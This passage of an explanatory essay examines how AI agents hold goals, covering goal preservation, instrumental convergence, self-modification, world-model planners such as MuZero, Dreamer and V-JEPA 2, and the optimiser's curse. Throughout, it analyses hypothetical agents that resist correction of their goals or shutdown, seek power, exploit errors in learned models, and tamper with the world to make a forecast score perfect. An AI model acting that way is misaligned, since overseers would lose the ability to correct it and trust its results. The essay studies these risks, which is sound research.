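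The dated scorer came from a reader who suggested treating the agent as having a single goal, "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips". The reader compared this to an order for cups that are green until 2025 and blue afterwards. This reading explains early preparation without appealing to the agent's future wants, but it means the agent's terminal goal never changes, whereas DL stipulated that it does.

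### Future goals in people

Some of the disagreement comes from human examples, where it is easy to mistake a change of means for a change of goal. The reader who asked DL about code described someone who hates chocolate but knows they will love it tomorrow. Buying chocolate today makes sense because the person's goal is to enjoy things both today and tomorrow, and only the means will change.

The reader's other example was a kind person with a 1% chance of turning into a violent psychopath because of a genetic disorder. This person would warn their friends and avoid collecting information about their weaknesses, even though it might become useful later. DL replied that the person could reasonably try to stop themselves but also order some torture equipment in case that failed. The reply is consistent, but few people who wanted to protect their friends would agree with it.

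DL also argued that an agent can never be sure its terminal goal won't change, so it should prepare for as many goals as possible by seeking power. DL compared this to a traveller who picks up a small mysterious object in case it proves useful. But the traveller is unsure what the object can do, not whether they will still want to travel comfortably. A cup-counting agent has reason to be cautious about a future self with an unknown goal only if that self might affect the number of cups. Long added that if the agent has no idea what its new goal will be, it could just as easily be to minimise paperclips, which would make a paperclip factory a bad preparation.

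### Survival before paperclips

DL had also argued that a paperclip maximiser would never make paperclips. Comets, aliens and unforeseen disasters might destroy it, and any energy it spent on paperclips would be unavailable for protecting itself. Since all its other priorities depend on its survival, DL saw no rational reason for it to spend less than 100% of its effort on survival, and the threats would probably never end.

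A LessWrong user who writes as Gerardus Mercator answered by writing down a scorer. The score of a strategy S is

u(S) = ∫ E[paperclips existing at time t | S] dt, from now onwards.

A paperclip counts for more the longer it lasts, as in Arbital's definition of a paperclip maximiser. Mercator compared two strategies. In strategy A, the agent devotes everything to survival and scores 0 because it never makes a paperclip. In strategy B, it makes one paperclip as quickly as possible and then devotes everything to survival. Strategy B scores p × x, where p is the chance of making the paperclip and x is how long the paperclip is expected to last. If p is 0.9 and x is 20 years, the score is 18 paperclip-years. Mercator accepted that strategy B would probably shorten the agent's expected life, but the formula contains no term for the agent's survival.

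One paperclip is enough to refute the 100% claim, but not to determine how much effort an agent should spend on survival. Suppose an agent that spends all its effort on safety has a 1% chance of destruction each year, an agent that spends half has a 2% chance, and an agent that spends none has a 10% chance. They can expect to last 100, 50 and 10 years. If full effort on production makes 1,000 paperclips a year and each paperclip lasts exactly one year, their scores are 0, 25,000 and 10,000. In this example, the agent should spend half its effort on safety, so DL was right that a paperclip maximiser may care a great deal about survival.

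Postponement is a harder problem for Mercator's scorer. Suppose every extra year spent on safety before production begins would increase the total number of paperclip-years. Waiting one more year would then always be better, but waiting forever would score nothing. As with the button in Wyeth and Hutter's example, no start date is best. An agent that reconsidered every year could end up behaving just as DL predicted. A scorer that gave less weight to later years could avoid this if the weights fell fast enough to offset the gains from waiting.

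DL came to agree with Mercator about survival, but then suggested that the agent would look for an objective goal instead. Mercator replied that the same calculation applies. Ignoring paperclips completely while searching for an objective goal would score badly on the agent's own utility function, so the agent wouldn't choose to do this unless the function already gave some value to objective goals.

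### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goals

The cup counter's decision to block the change is an example of goal preservation. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) explains the usual argument with the example of a paperclip maximiser considering whether to switch to preserving ecosystems. The maximiser chooses whichever option would lead to more paperclips, which is normally to keep its present goal.

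Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would tend to preserve its goals for this reason. Goal preservation became part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes one exception, an agent that changes its goals so that it will always honour contracts, which may persuade other agents to make deals with it.

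Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, even in ordinary cases. They distinguish means-rationality, which is about choosing suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is about choosing ends for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a similar definition of the first. Supporters of instrumental convergence want the thesis to apply whatever an agent's final goals are, so they can appeal only to means-rationality. The argument then goes like this:

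1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it.
3. If the agent later does nothing towards the old goal, it isn't neglecting any goal it has.
4. So there is no time at which abandoning the goal makes the agent means-irrational.

This is more plausible if means-rationality forbids combinations of attitudes, as some philosophers think. One such combination is intending to pass a test, believing that this requires studying, and not intending to study. A student can escape it by deciding to study or by giving up on passing the test.

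Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it can be rational. Southan claims only that abandoning the goal isn't irrational, and denies predicting what AI systems will do.

The main objection is that the agent is irrational when it decides to let its goal go, even though it fails to achieve the goal only later. In the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic made this point by adapting one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. When she decides not to press the button, she still wants a blue wall and knows she is giving up a necessary means of getting one.

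Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection. They answered that means-rationality normally forbids an agent to give up something it will need later, but that the goal itself is an exception. By the time Marian fails to finish the wall, a blue wall is no longer her goal. The critic replied that an agent is irrational if it doesn't take the necessary means, whether or not it still has the goal when it fails. The critic seems right if having a goal on Monday includes caring about what happens on Tuesday. Southan's reply works only for a goal that stops applying to Tuesday if the agent no longer has it then.

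### The scorers behind the dispute

Another participant in the discussion expressed the difference in symbols. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, let V_t be the function that represents the agent's goal at that time, and let V₀ be its goal now. An agent could maximise either

E[Σ V₀(s_t)] or E[Σ V_t(s_t)].

The first formula scores the whole future by the present goal, as the cup counter does. Most of Southan's critics have this kind of scorer in mind. If a blue wall on the second day is worth 1, Marian scores 1 for pressing the button and 0 for not pressing it, so the scorer penalises the change of goal without a separate instruction to protect the goal. The cup counter resists a change because it would mean fewer cups, which contradicts the claim by one of DL's readers that an agent would resist only if its terminal goal included such an instruction.

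The second formula is the stored-function scorer. It is the closest of the three to Southan's position, because it judges each moment by the goal the agent has then. However, Southan rejects the comparison with an agent that tries to maximise its own satisfaction. Southan holds that abandoning a goal leaves nothing unsatisfied, but that the agent needn't gain anything from it. But the stored-function scorer would give the agent a strong reason to adopt an easier goal.

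A cake example from the discussion shows how hard it is to write a truly neutral scorer. Ronya has the goal of eating cake when offered it, and on Monday night she is deciding whether to abandon this goal. A critic counted no failures if she keeps the goal and one if she abandons it, because she would then refuse a cake on Tuesday. Southan counted no failures either way, because refusing the cake wouldn't conflict with any goal she had by then. Minimising Southan's count therefore gives a tie. But if there is a 10% chance that Ronya will drop the cake before she can eat it, keeping the goal gives an expected 0.1 failures and abandoning it still gives none, so minimising the count favours abandoning the goal.

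Southan also suggested that an agent could judge the future by its present goal but ignore any failures that come after it loses that goal. This resembles the dated scorer, with "while I still want cake" in place of "before midnight". The rule is fixed and covers the whole future, but it doesn't penalise the agent for losing the goal. So whether a whole-future scorer protects a goal depends on whether the goal contains such a condition.

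Some critics thought the paper must be about short-sighted agents. Suppose an agent makes ten paperclips a day and can choose between two actions on the first of ten days. Both produce ten paperclips that day, but one also changes the agent's goal to baking cakes. A scorer that counts only the first day gives each action 10, while one that counts all ten days gives 100 to keeping the goal and 10 to changing it. Southan replied that the argument doesn't depend on short-sightedness and that the real disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. Another critic said that a goal without any desire to see it achieved isn't a goal in the ordinary sense.

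The timing problem refutes the claim that rationality alone makes every agent protect its goals, because a goal that lapses when the agent stops holding it is conceivable. It gives much less reason to expect a cup counter to let its goal change. A predictor-scorer agent takes the action with the highest score, whether or not a philosopher would call another action rational. Southan found it plausible that AI systems will have self-protecting goals, but noted that this conclusion depends on assumptions about how people will build them.

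### What the predictor contributes to goal preservation

An agent whose scorer penalises a change of goal must also foresee the effects of that change. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three agents that can rewrite themselves. The "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. The "ignorant" agent uses its current utility function, but assumes that it will keep acting as it does now. The "realistic" agent also uses its current function, and correctly predicts how a rewritten version of itself would behave.

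In one of their examples, an agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The hedonistic agent gives this rewrite a score of 10, which it can't exceed by playing chess normally. The realistic agent predicts that its future self would stop trying to win, so it leaves its utility function alone.

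The ignorant agent may rewrite itself by accident because rewriting itself and leaving itself alone get the same score. The cup counter would have the same problem if its predictor predicted that the agent would make 50 more cups on 1 January whatever its goal was. Blocking the change and allowing it would then both score 100, so the agent would have no reason to protect its goal, even though its scorer had not changed.

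Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with the best policy will make only harmless changes to itself. They admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology, because these agents by definition judge everything by their original utility function. The theorem doesn't rule out the agent tampering with the information that its utility function receives. And if the designers make a mistake in that function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it.

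Whether the agent resists the change depends on what else the scorer counts. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that even if survival helps with one of an agent's final goals, it may not help with all of them together, because those goals may include respecting what people prefer. The same applies to keeping a goal. Suppose the cup counter also loses 60 points for defying its owner, who wants it to switch to paperclips. Blocking the change would then score 100 − 60 = 40 and allowing it would score 50, so the agent would allow it. With a penalty of 40 points, blocking would score 60, so the agent would block the change.

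## Working planners: MuZero, Dreamer and V-JEPA 2

In the cup puzzle, anyone who reads the scorer can work out what the agent will do. Engineers who build predictor-scorer agents can rarely do this, because they have to train the predictor on data. They usually train part of the scorer too, since nobody can write down how good a half-finished game of chess is. The goal may then be in the reward the engineers wrote, in a network's estimate of future reward, or in a picture that somebody gives the agent.

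### MuZero, whose predictor forecasts scores

DeepMind's program AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi by searching through possible moves, using the rules to work out which position each move would lead to. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its successor, MuZero, which is not given the rules and learns from play what follows from each move. MuZero predicts only three things: the immediate reward, the total reward to expect from then on (the value), and the move that a search would probably choose (the policy).

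MuZero's first network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The third estimates the value and the policy from any hidden state. MuZero uses all three to look ahead, simulating 800 continuations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. Training adjusts the networks so that their predictions better match the rewards MuZero received, the moves its search favoured and the outcome of the game. In Atari games, a sum of actual rewards plus a later value estimate is used as the outcome, so the third network is trained partly on its own estimates.

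Suppose a reward counts 0.9 times as much for each step of delay. MuZero predicts that one move will bring 5 points and lead to a state worth 10, and another will bring nothing at first but lead to a state worth 20. The first scores 5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14 and the second scores 0.9 × 20 = 18, so MuZero favours the second. In chess, the only reward is −1, 0 or 1 at the end, so MuZero scores moves entirely by the estimated value of the states they lead to until its search can reach a finished game.

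MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games and beat the best previous Atari program in 42 of 57 games.

Because part of the scorer sits inside the predictor, it is hard to give MuZero a different goal. The paperclip-counting agent could start counting cups overnight because its forecasts described whole states of affairs, including the cups. MuZero's hidden state doesn't have to match the real state of the world, or even contain enough information to redraw the board. A MuZero trained to run the paperclip factory would have no reason to keep track of the kiln, and a new scorer couldn't count cups that the model had left out. (The theorem that capable agents contain predictive models doesn't guarantee otherwise, because it applies to agents that can pursue many different goals.)

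Shah imagines reversing the rules of noughts and crosses so that three in a row loses. Under these rules, a trained MuZero would keep trying to make three in a row, probably with some skill, because its value estimates come from games in which three in a row won. One could still predict its behaviour by treating the old reward as its goal. The new reward would have no effect until engineers resumed training.

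### Dreamer, trained on imagined futures

MuZero played Atari games well even when it chose moves from its policy with almost no search. Google DeepMind's Dreamer always chooses actions from its policy, and uses its predictor only for training. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third version, DreamerV3, which has three parts. A world model predicts what the agent will see and what reward it will get, a critic estimates the total future reward from each predicted situation, and an actor chooses the actions. The actor trains on predicted runs of 16 steps, and training reinforces actions that lead to a higher total reward than the critic estimated.

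Dreamer's world model is trained to reconstruct what the agent sees, so it retains a lot of information unrelated to reward. Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3's performance depended mostly on this training signal. Engineers could therefore keep much of the predictor and train a new actor and critic for another goal, which would be much harder with MuZero.

Most of the score comes from the critic's estimate of rewards beyond the 16 imagined steps. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.997, so if rewards arrived at a steady rate, those later rewards would make up 0.997^16, or about 95%, of the discounted total.

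DreamerV3's best-known test was to get a diamond in Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and make them into tools. This takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 learned without human examples, using only rewards for a sequence of twelve items ending with the diamond. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps, and none of the other algorithms in the comparison found any. The researchers simplified the controls by using single commands for crafting and making blocks break faster than usual.

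DreamerV3 collects wood and makes tools because those bring rewards of their own, and for most of the game getting a diamond is not its goal. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.997. A diamond twenty minutes away is 24,000 steps away, so its weight is 0.997^24,000, or about 5 × 10^−32, and it has practically no effect on the score at the start of a game. Even a diamond 100 seconds away has only 0.25% of the weight of one that the agent is about to pick up.

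The next version, Dreamer 4, never plays Minecraft during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The actor first learns to imitate the players and then practises inside the world model. In 1,000 one-hour test games, all in new worlds, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and got a diamond 0.7% of the time. Gemma 3, a model pretrained on images and text and then trained to imitate the same players, made an iron pickaxe 11% of the time.

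Dreamer 4's 0.7% is the share of individual games in which it got a diamond, while DreamerV3's ten out of ten is the share of training runs that ever found one, so the figures don't show that Dreamer 4 is worse. Dreamer 4 also had to use an ordinary mouse and keyboard, and it was the first agent to get a diamond by learning only from recordings.

Dreamer 4's predictor and scorer share one large network. The parts that predict rewards and choose actions can use the world model's representations, but the designers blocked the world model from accessing the current task. Otherwise, the world model might learn from recordings of successful players that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to mine one, treat the task as a cause of the diamonds, and predict them whatever the agent did.

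During the test, people supplied the long-range plan as a fixed sequence of prompts, which moved the agent through a series of tasks that led to the diamond. The agent's goal at any moment was to complete the current task, and it did not need to plan for the diamond until the prompts reached that step.

### V-JEPA 2, which receives its goal as a picture

V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot version of Meta's video model V-JEPA 2, is closer to the simple design because its goal stays outside the trained networks. JEPA stands for joint embedding predictive architecture, a kind of model that predicts an abstract encoding of the next image instead of its pixels. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained the robot version's predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, without rewards, task names, or labels for success or failure.

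A user gives the robot a picture of the desired result. The planner then looks for actions a that minimise

E(a) = ‖P(a; s, z) − z_g‖₁,

where z encodes the current camera image, s is the position of the robot's hand, P is the predicted encoding after the actions, and z_g encodes the goal picture. The double bars with the small 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences, in this case over 16 × 16 × 1,408 = 360,448 numbers. The best action is the one with the smallest distance, so the scorer is this distance with a minus sign.

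In the robot tests, the planner sampled 800 possible actions, found the ones with the smallest predicted distances, and sampled 800 more around those. After ten rounds, the robot carried out the resulting action, took a new picture and planned again. Planning each action took 16 seconds.

The tests used robot arms in two labs that didn't appear in the training videos. The table shows average success rates, with ten trials of each task in each lab. Octo is a model that the researchers trained to imitate human operators.

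| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The rates are rough, and oddly, the robot succeeded more often at placing a box than at just grasping one. A planner built on the video generator Cosmos took four minutes per action and failed every pick-and-place trial.

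The robot needed extra help to pick up and place objects. It planned one action at a time, choosing the movement that would immediately bring the scene closest to the goal picture. If the picture showed a cup and the robot's hand at the far side of the table, the robot could improve its score by moving its empty hand there. People therefore supplied two intermediate pictures, one of the robot grasping the object and one of the object near its destination, and the robot worked towards each picture for a fixed number of steps. An observer would predict the robot's behaviour better by assuming its goal was to get closer to the current picture with every action than by assuming its goal was to bring about the final picture.

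A picture also shows things the user doesn't care about, such as the lighting, and the encoder's training determines how much each one affects the distance. A convincing imitation of a cup would score as well as a real one, just as a photograph of the diamond could pass for the diamond itself on the vault's camera.

### LeCun's separate cost module

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed building a complete agent this way in 2022. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes an agent made of six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts how that state would change under a proposed sequence of actions. A cost module converts predicted states into a single number, which LeCun describes as the agent's level of discomfort. An actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest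 cost. The other two modules are a short-term memory and a "configurator", which adjusts the rest of the system to the task.

The cost module has two parts, an intrinsic cost and a critic. Engineers hard-wire the intrinsic cost, which covers things like damage to the machine and violations of fixed rules. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. An engineer can find and read the written part of the scorer because it is separate from the learned part.

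Training can't change the intrinsic cost. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique of the design, quotes LeCun's explanation that this is meant to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". But a fixed scorer can still fail if learning changes what the world model's representations mean, as happened with the scorer written for atoms.

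LeCun still uses the design. His April 2026 lecture slides, *World Models*, include a "task objective" that measures whether a predicted outcome accomplishes the task, and "guardrail objectives" for safety. He recommends planning instead of reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. He would use reinforcement learning only to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't produce the predicted outcome.

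In one of LeCun's examples, an agent plans a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The planner's highest level tries to reduce the distance to Paris and sets a subgoal for the level below, which tries to reduce the distance to the airport. Getting to the airport is only a means for the agent as a whole, but it is the lower level's goal. If the airline cancelled the flight, the lower level would keep heading for the airport until the higher level made a new plan.

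A guardrail's effect depends on how engineers combine its cost with the task cost. Suppose one plan completes the task with a task cost of 0 but has a guardrail cost of 5, while a safer plan has a task cost of 8 and a guardrail cost of 0. A planner that adds the two costs chooses the unsafe plan, because its total is 5 and the safer plan's is 8. It would choose the safer plan if engineers weighted the guardrail cost more than 1.6 times as heavily as the task cost, or if they ruled out any plan with a guardrail cost above 0. In each case, the guardrail applies to the states that the world model predicts, so it can't prevent harm that the model doesn't predict.

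LeCun is now executive chairman of the start-up AMI Labs, according to Brown University (2026), and IBM puts its funding at $1.03 billion. In his slides, he describes planning with a world model as the way AMI Labs' systems work, but presents the complete architecture as a long-term vision. Research on its components is advancing quickly. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) introduced a model that learns both to predict the next state and to suggest actions, which a planner can then compare. It planned 32 times faster than earlier JEPA planners and raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks.

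### Why search finds the model's mistakes

An action can get the highest score because it is good or because the predictor overrates it. The more actions a planner compares, the more likely the predictor is to badly overrate at least one.

Suppose 100 actions are all worth 0, and the predictor's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate has a 0.62% chance of being above 2.5, but the chance that at least one of the 100 is above 2.5 is 1 − 0.9938^100, or about 46%. The highest estimate averages about 2.5, so an agent that takes the action with the highest estimate expects about 2.5 on average and gets 0. With 10 actions the average highest estimate would be 1.5, and with 10,000 it would be 3.9. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

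The agent gets less than it predicted, but no other choice would have been better, because every action is worthless. Suppose it also has a familiar action that is worth 1, and the predictor estimates this one exactly. The agent will choose it only if all 100 other estimates are below 1, and the chance of that is 0.8413^100, or about 3 in 100 million. The agent will almost always choose a worthless action that it has overestimated instead.

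Real prediction errors are less independent than this, because a model that is wrong about one movement is probably wrong about similar ones. This gives the search fewer separate chances to find an error, but the model can also overrate a whole group of similar actions, in which case averaging over them doesn't help.

In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of a video game about dodging fireballs, where the score was the number of time steps it survived. The agent exploited the model's errors by moving in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting and made fireballs disappear as they formed. It averaged 2,086 steps in the model but only 193 in the actual game, where an agent moving at random averaged 210. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random, the trick became less reliable. At the best setting, the agent averaged 918 steps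 in the model and 1,092 in the game. With still more randomness, its average in the game fell to 753.

Longer searches don't always have this effect. In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to ten seconds per move, about 100 times longer than in training, and it still did as well as a program with a perfect model of the rules. In Atari games, the benefit of searching levelled off at around 100 simulations, "perhaps because of greater model inaccuracy". This levelling off is weak evidence of exploitation, since it would also happen if there were little left to gain.

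If MuZero takes an action it has overrated and gets a poor result, further training lowers the estimate. DreamerV3 is corrected in the same way. But the agent has to make its mistakes in the real environment, which is acceptable in a video game but may be dangerous for a robot. DreamerV3's 100 million steps are equivalent to more than 2,700 full-length games of Minecraft.

Dreamer 4 can't correct itself in this way because it learns only from recordings, so its designers tried to prevent the errors. Half of its training clips show players completing a task. The world model doesn't learn from these clips, because they would make it predict success too often, which Hafner and colleagues call "optimistic generations". The actor also gets a penalty for behaving differently from π₀, a frozen copy of the policy that imitates human players. If π is the actor's current policy, the penalty in each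 situation is

0.3 × Σ π(a) × ln(π(a)/π₀(a)), summing over all actions a.

If the actor always takes an action that the copy takes half the time, the penalty is 0.3 × ln 2, or about 0.21. If the copy takes that action one time in a thousand, the penalty is about 2.07. The penalty discourages the actor from exploiting glitches in the world model, but it equally discourages good ideas that no human player had.

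*V-JEPA 2* limited each movement to about 13 centimetres because the training videos contained few large movements. Frequent replanning also helped. In one test, the action with the smallest predicted distance was only about half as large as the movement the robot needed. If every action covered half of the remaining distance, about 6% would be left after four actions. But because it planned in such short steps, the robot needed intermediate pictures.

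Another remedy is to lower each estimate according to how unreliable it is. If the true values of actions vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate has noise with standard deviation n, the best correction is to multiply the estimate by 1/(1 + n²). A familiar action with an estimate of 2 and noise of 0.5 then scores 1.6, while an unfamiliar action with an estimate of 3 and noise of 2 scores 0.6. This works if the predictor can estimate its own noise accurately, which is hardest in unfamiliar situations. Engineers often train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of noise, but this takes more computing power and misses errors that the models share.

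### Changing the target after training

One way to find the goal in each system is to ask what would happen if people changed the target after training had finished.

| System | What people specify | What chooses the action | Effect of a new target without further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | The rewards in a game | A search using predicted rewards, values and moves | None |
| DreamerV3 | Rewards for twelve items | The actor | None |
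| Dreamer 4 | Twenty tasks and a sequence of prompts | The actor, given the current task | Immediate if it is one of the twenty tasks |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | A goal picture | A search for the smallest predicted distance | Immediate |
| LeCun's design | Hard-wired costs and a task objective | A search for the lowest predicted cost | Immediate for a new task objective, but the critic may need retraining |

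V-JEPA 2-AC's goal is therefore to minimize the distance to the target image, as measured by its encoder. MuZero's learned reward and value estimates guide its search, so they are the best candidate for its goal after training. MuZero learned these estimates from the written reward, but that reward no longer affects what it does.

DreamerV3 is a less clear case, because deleting its critic after training wouldn't change its actions. The trained agent has no working scorer, so it doesn't have a goal in the sense of a function that ranks outcomes. It may still have one in Shah's sense, if a goal such as collecting the next item predicts what it does in worlds it has never seen. The same could be true of LeCun's design, because LeCun (2022) also proposed using the planner's choices to train a policy that can act without planning.

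Knowing the written reward isn't enough to predict what such a policy will do. Ha and Schmidhuber rewarded their agent for surviving, which in the actual game meant dodging fireballs. The agent instead repeated the movements that had stopped the monsters in its learned model from shooting, and it died sooner than an agent moving at random.

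## A predictor that chooses what to compute and observe

MuZero's engineers set the number of continuations it would examine before each chess move, and its search algorithm selected which ones. Any predictor with limited time and more than one way to use it must make a similar choice, even without a scorer. If making that choice well counts as pursuing a goal, then an agent's goals don't come from its scorer alone.

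Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a predictor that chooses what to compute and observe is steering. Accurate forecasts sometimes depend on physical theories that nobody has found yet. Finding them requires designing experiments, building the apparatus, and changing the plan when, for example, the magnets turn out to be too weak. Choosing which thoughts to think, and in what order, is also steering, though people mostly do it without noticing. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody can get a trustworthy superintelligence by building one that only predicts.

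Arbital makes a similar concession while defending the orthogonality thesis. A paperclip maximiser needs answers to questions of fact, but an efficient one must also decide which experiments to run and which questions deserve computing power, and this choice "seems to invoke some ordering". Arbital's answer is instrumental convergence. Some knowledge leads to more paperclips than other knowledge, so the agent can rank questions by how many paperclips their answers would lead to. That works for an agent with a scorer, but a predictor on its own would have to rank its questions by something else, most obviously the accuracy of its forecasts.

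### What a measurement is worth

Decision theorists already have a way of ranking measurements. The value of information, which Ronald Howard introduced in 1966, is the expected score of the best action after seeing a measurement's result, minus the expected score of the best action without it:

VOI = Σ P(m) × max EU(a | m) − max EU(a), summing over the possible results m,

where each maximum is over the available actions a.

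Take the agent that can either open a factory, with a 60% chance of making 1,000 paperclips, or buy wire and be certain of making 400. Before deciding, it can do a trial run of the machinery or call the supplier. The trial run has a 75% chance of going well. If it does, the factory's chance of success rises to 70%, and if it doesn't, the chance falls to 30%. The call has a 20% chance of revealing that the factory is certain to succeed. Otherwise, the chance of success falls to 50%.

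| Measurement | Expected paperclips | Average logarithmic grade of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | −0.67 |
| Trial run | 625 | −0.61 |
| Call to the supplier | 600 | −0.55 |

The trial run raises the expected number of paperclips by 25, to 0.75 × 700 + 0.25 × 400 = 625, because a bad result would make the agent switch to wire. The call is worth nothing to the agent, which would open the factory whatever the supplier said. But a predictor that chooses observations only to improve its grade should make the call, because the call improves the forecast more than the trial run does.

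Accuracy can rank measurements without the scorer, and its ranking can differ from the scorer's. But accuracy isn't a complete standard, because it doesn't determine how much each question counts. A predictor with a spare hour might improve its forecast of steel prices or its forecast of the weather, and which is better depends on that weighting. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast accuracy, which converges, with steering, which doesn't. That is right about the answer to any one question, but two equally skilled predictors could still divide their effort differently because somebody gave them different lists of questions.

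### What a calculation is worth

The same reasoning applies to thinking. I. J. Good suggested in 1968 that a chess program could control its search this way, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later developed the idea and tested it on Othello. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from doing that computation and then continuing in the best way, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. The predictor-scorer design can then choose computations as it chooses actions. Its states are the machine's beliefs, and its options are to run one of the available computations or to stop thinking and act.

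A calculation can be informative even though it adds no new facts. *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011) treats the value of computational information as a special case of the value of information, and gives the example of testing whether a number is prime. The number already determines the answer, but someone who hasn't done the divisions can still be unsure, and can spend effort to find out.

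*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2014) proves a limit on how much computation is worthwhile. If every computation lowers the score by the same amount, the best policy's average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by that amount. Knowing for certain whether the factory would succeed would raise the agent's expected score from 600 to 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 400 = 760, a gain of 160. If each simulation lowers the score by two paperclips, the agent should run no more than 80 simulations on average.

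In a particular case the agent may run many more simulations. Hay and colleagues give the example of an option whose success rate is equally likely to be 1/3 or 2/3, and a rival that succeeds half the time. If two simulations of the uncertain option give one success and one failure, they cancel out, and the agent is as unsure as before and has the same reason to continue. Each pair has a 4/9 chance of cancelling (Hay and colleagues print 1/3). A long run of such pairs is unlikely but possible, so an agent following the best policy can use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth.

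Ranking computations one at a time isn't enough, either. A rule that assumes it can do at most one more computation tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes several. If each bad simulation lowered the factory's chance of success by ten points, one would leave it at 50%, still better than wire, but three would lower it to 30%, making wire the better choice. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's description of good thinking as a kind of planning.

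Working out what a measurement is worth also takes computing, which could lead to a regress. Tolpin and Shimony (2010) found in *Rational Value of Information Estimation for Measurement Selection* that crude estimates of the value often suffice, and that they saved a good deal of computing with little loss in the quality of the final decision. At some point, though, the machine has to follow a rule it hasn't evaluated, which it got from a programmer or from training.

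### Three kinds of predictor

Even if prediction requires steering, the predictor may not have to do it. A fixed predictor, such as a program that runs the same equations every time somebody asks about the tides, makes no choices. It may still be very accurate, because people did all the steering when they chose the equations, collected the measurements and decided how finely to calculate.

Gwern argues that agents learn better than tools. This is a reason for engineers to replace a fixed predictor, but it doesn't mean the predictor has a goal.

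A self-directing predictor ranks its own computations by how much each should improve the forecast. It has options, expectations about them and a score for each, so it has a goal in the least demanding sense. It may also have one in Shah's sense, since an observer could predict its next computation by asking which would help the forecast most. But it ranks only computations. If it has a minute to forecast the price of steel, it will choose the computations it expects to help most in that minute, but it won't try to get more time because that isn't one of its options.

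An experimenting predictor can also act on the world for the sake of accuracy. It could do the trial run or call the supplier. It could also cut the factory's power and forecast a 0% chance of success, which would be certain to come true and would earn a grade of 0, the highest possible. The best measurement in the table earns −0.55. The logarithmic rule rewards honest forecasts, but it gives no extra credit for finding out what will happen instead of deciding it. (A forecast can also change what happens merely because people hear it, even if the forecaster has no other way to act.)

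The boundary between the last two isn't perfectly sharp, because every calculation uses electricity and gives off heat. But if the ranking depends only on how a calculation changes the forecast, the predictor won't choose a calculation for its effect on the power supply, although it may affect the power supply by accident.

### From choosing computations to seeking power

DL, who devised the cup puzzle, published a conversation with the chatbot Claude in *Alignment is not intelligent*. Claude suggested an intelligence that models the world but can't act, then noticed that such an intelligence would still have to choose what to compute. "Computing is acting," DL replied. DL had already argued that even an intelligence with no preferences would seek power, to keep its options open in case it acquired some later, and Claude eventually agreed.

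Mercator thought the remark about computing was reasonable and took it to suggest that anything intelligent can probably be construed as having a goal, but saw no logical connection between having some goal and having the goal of maximum power.

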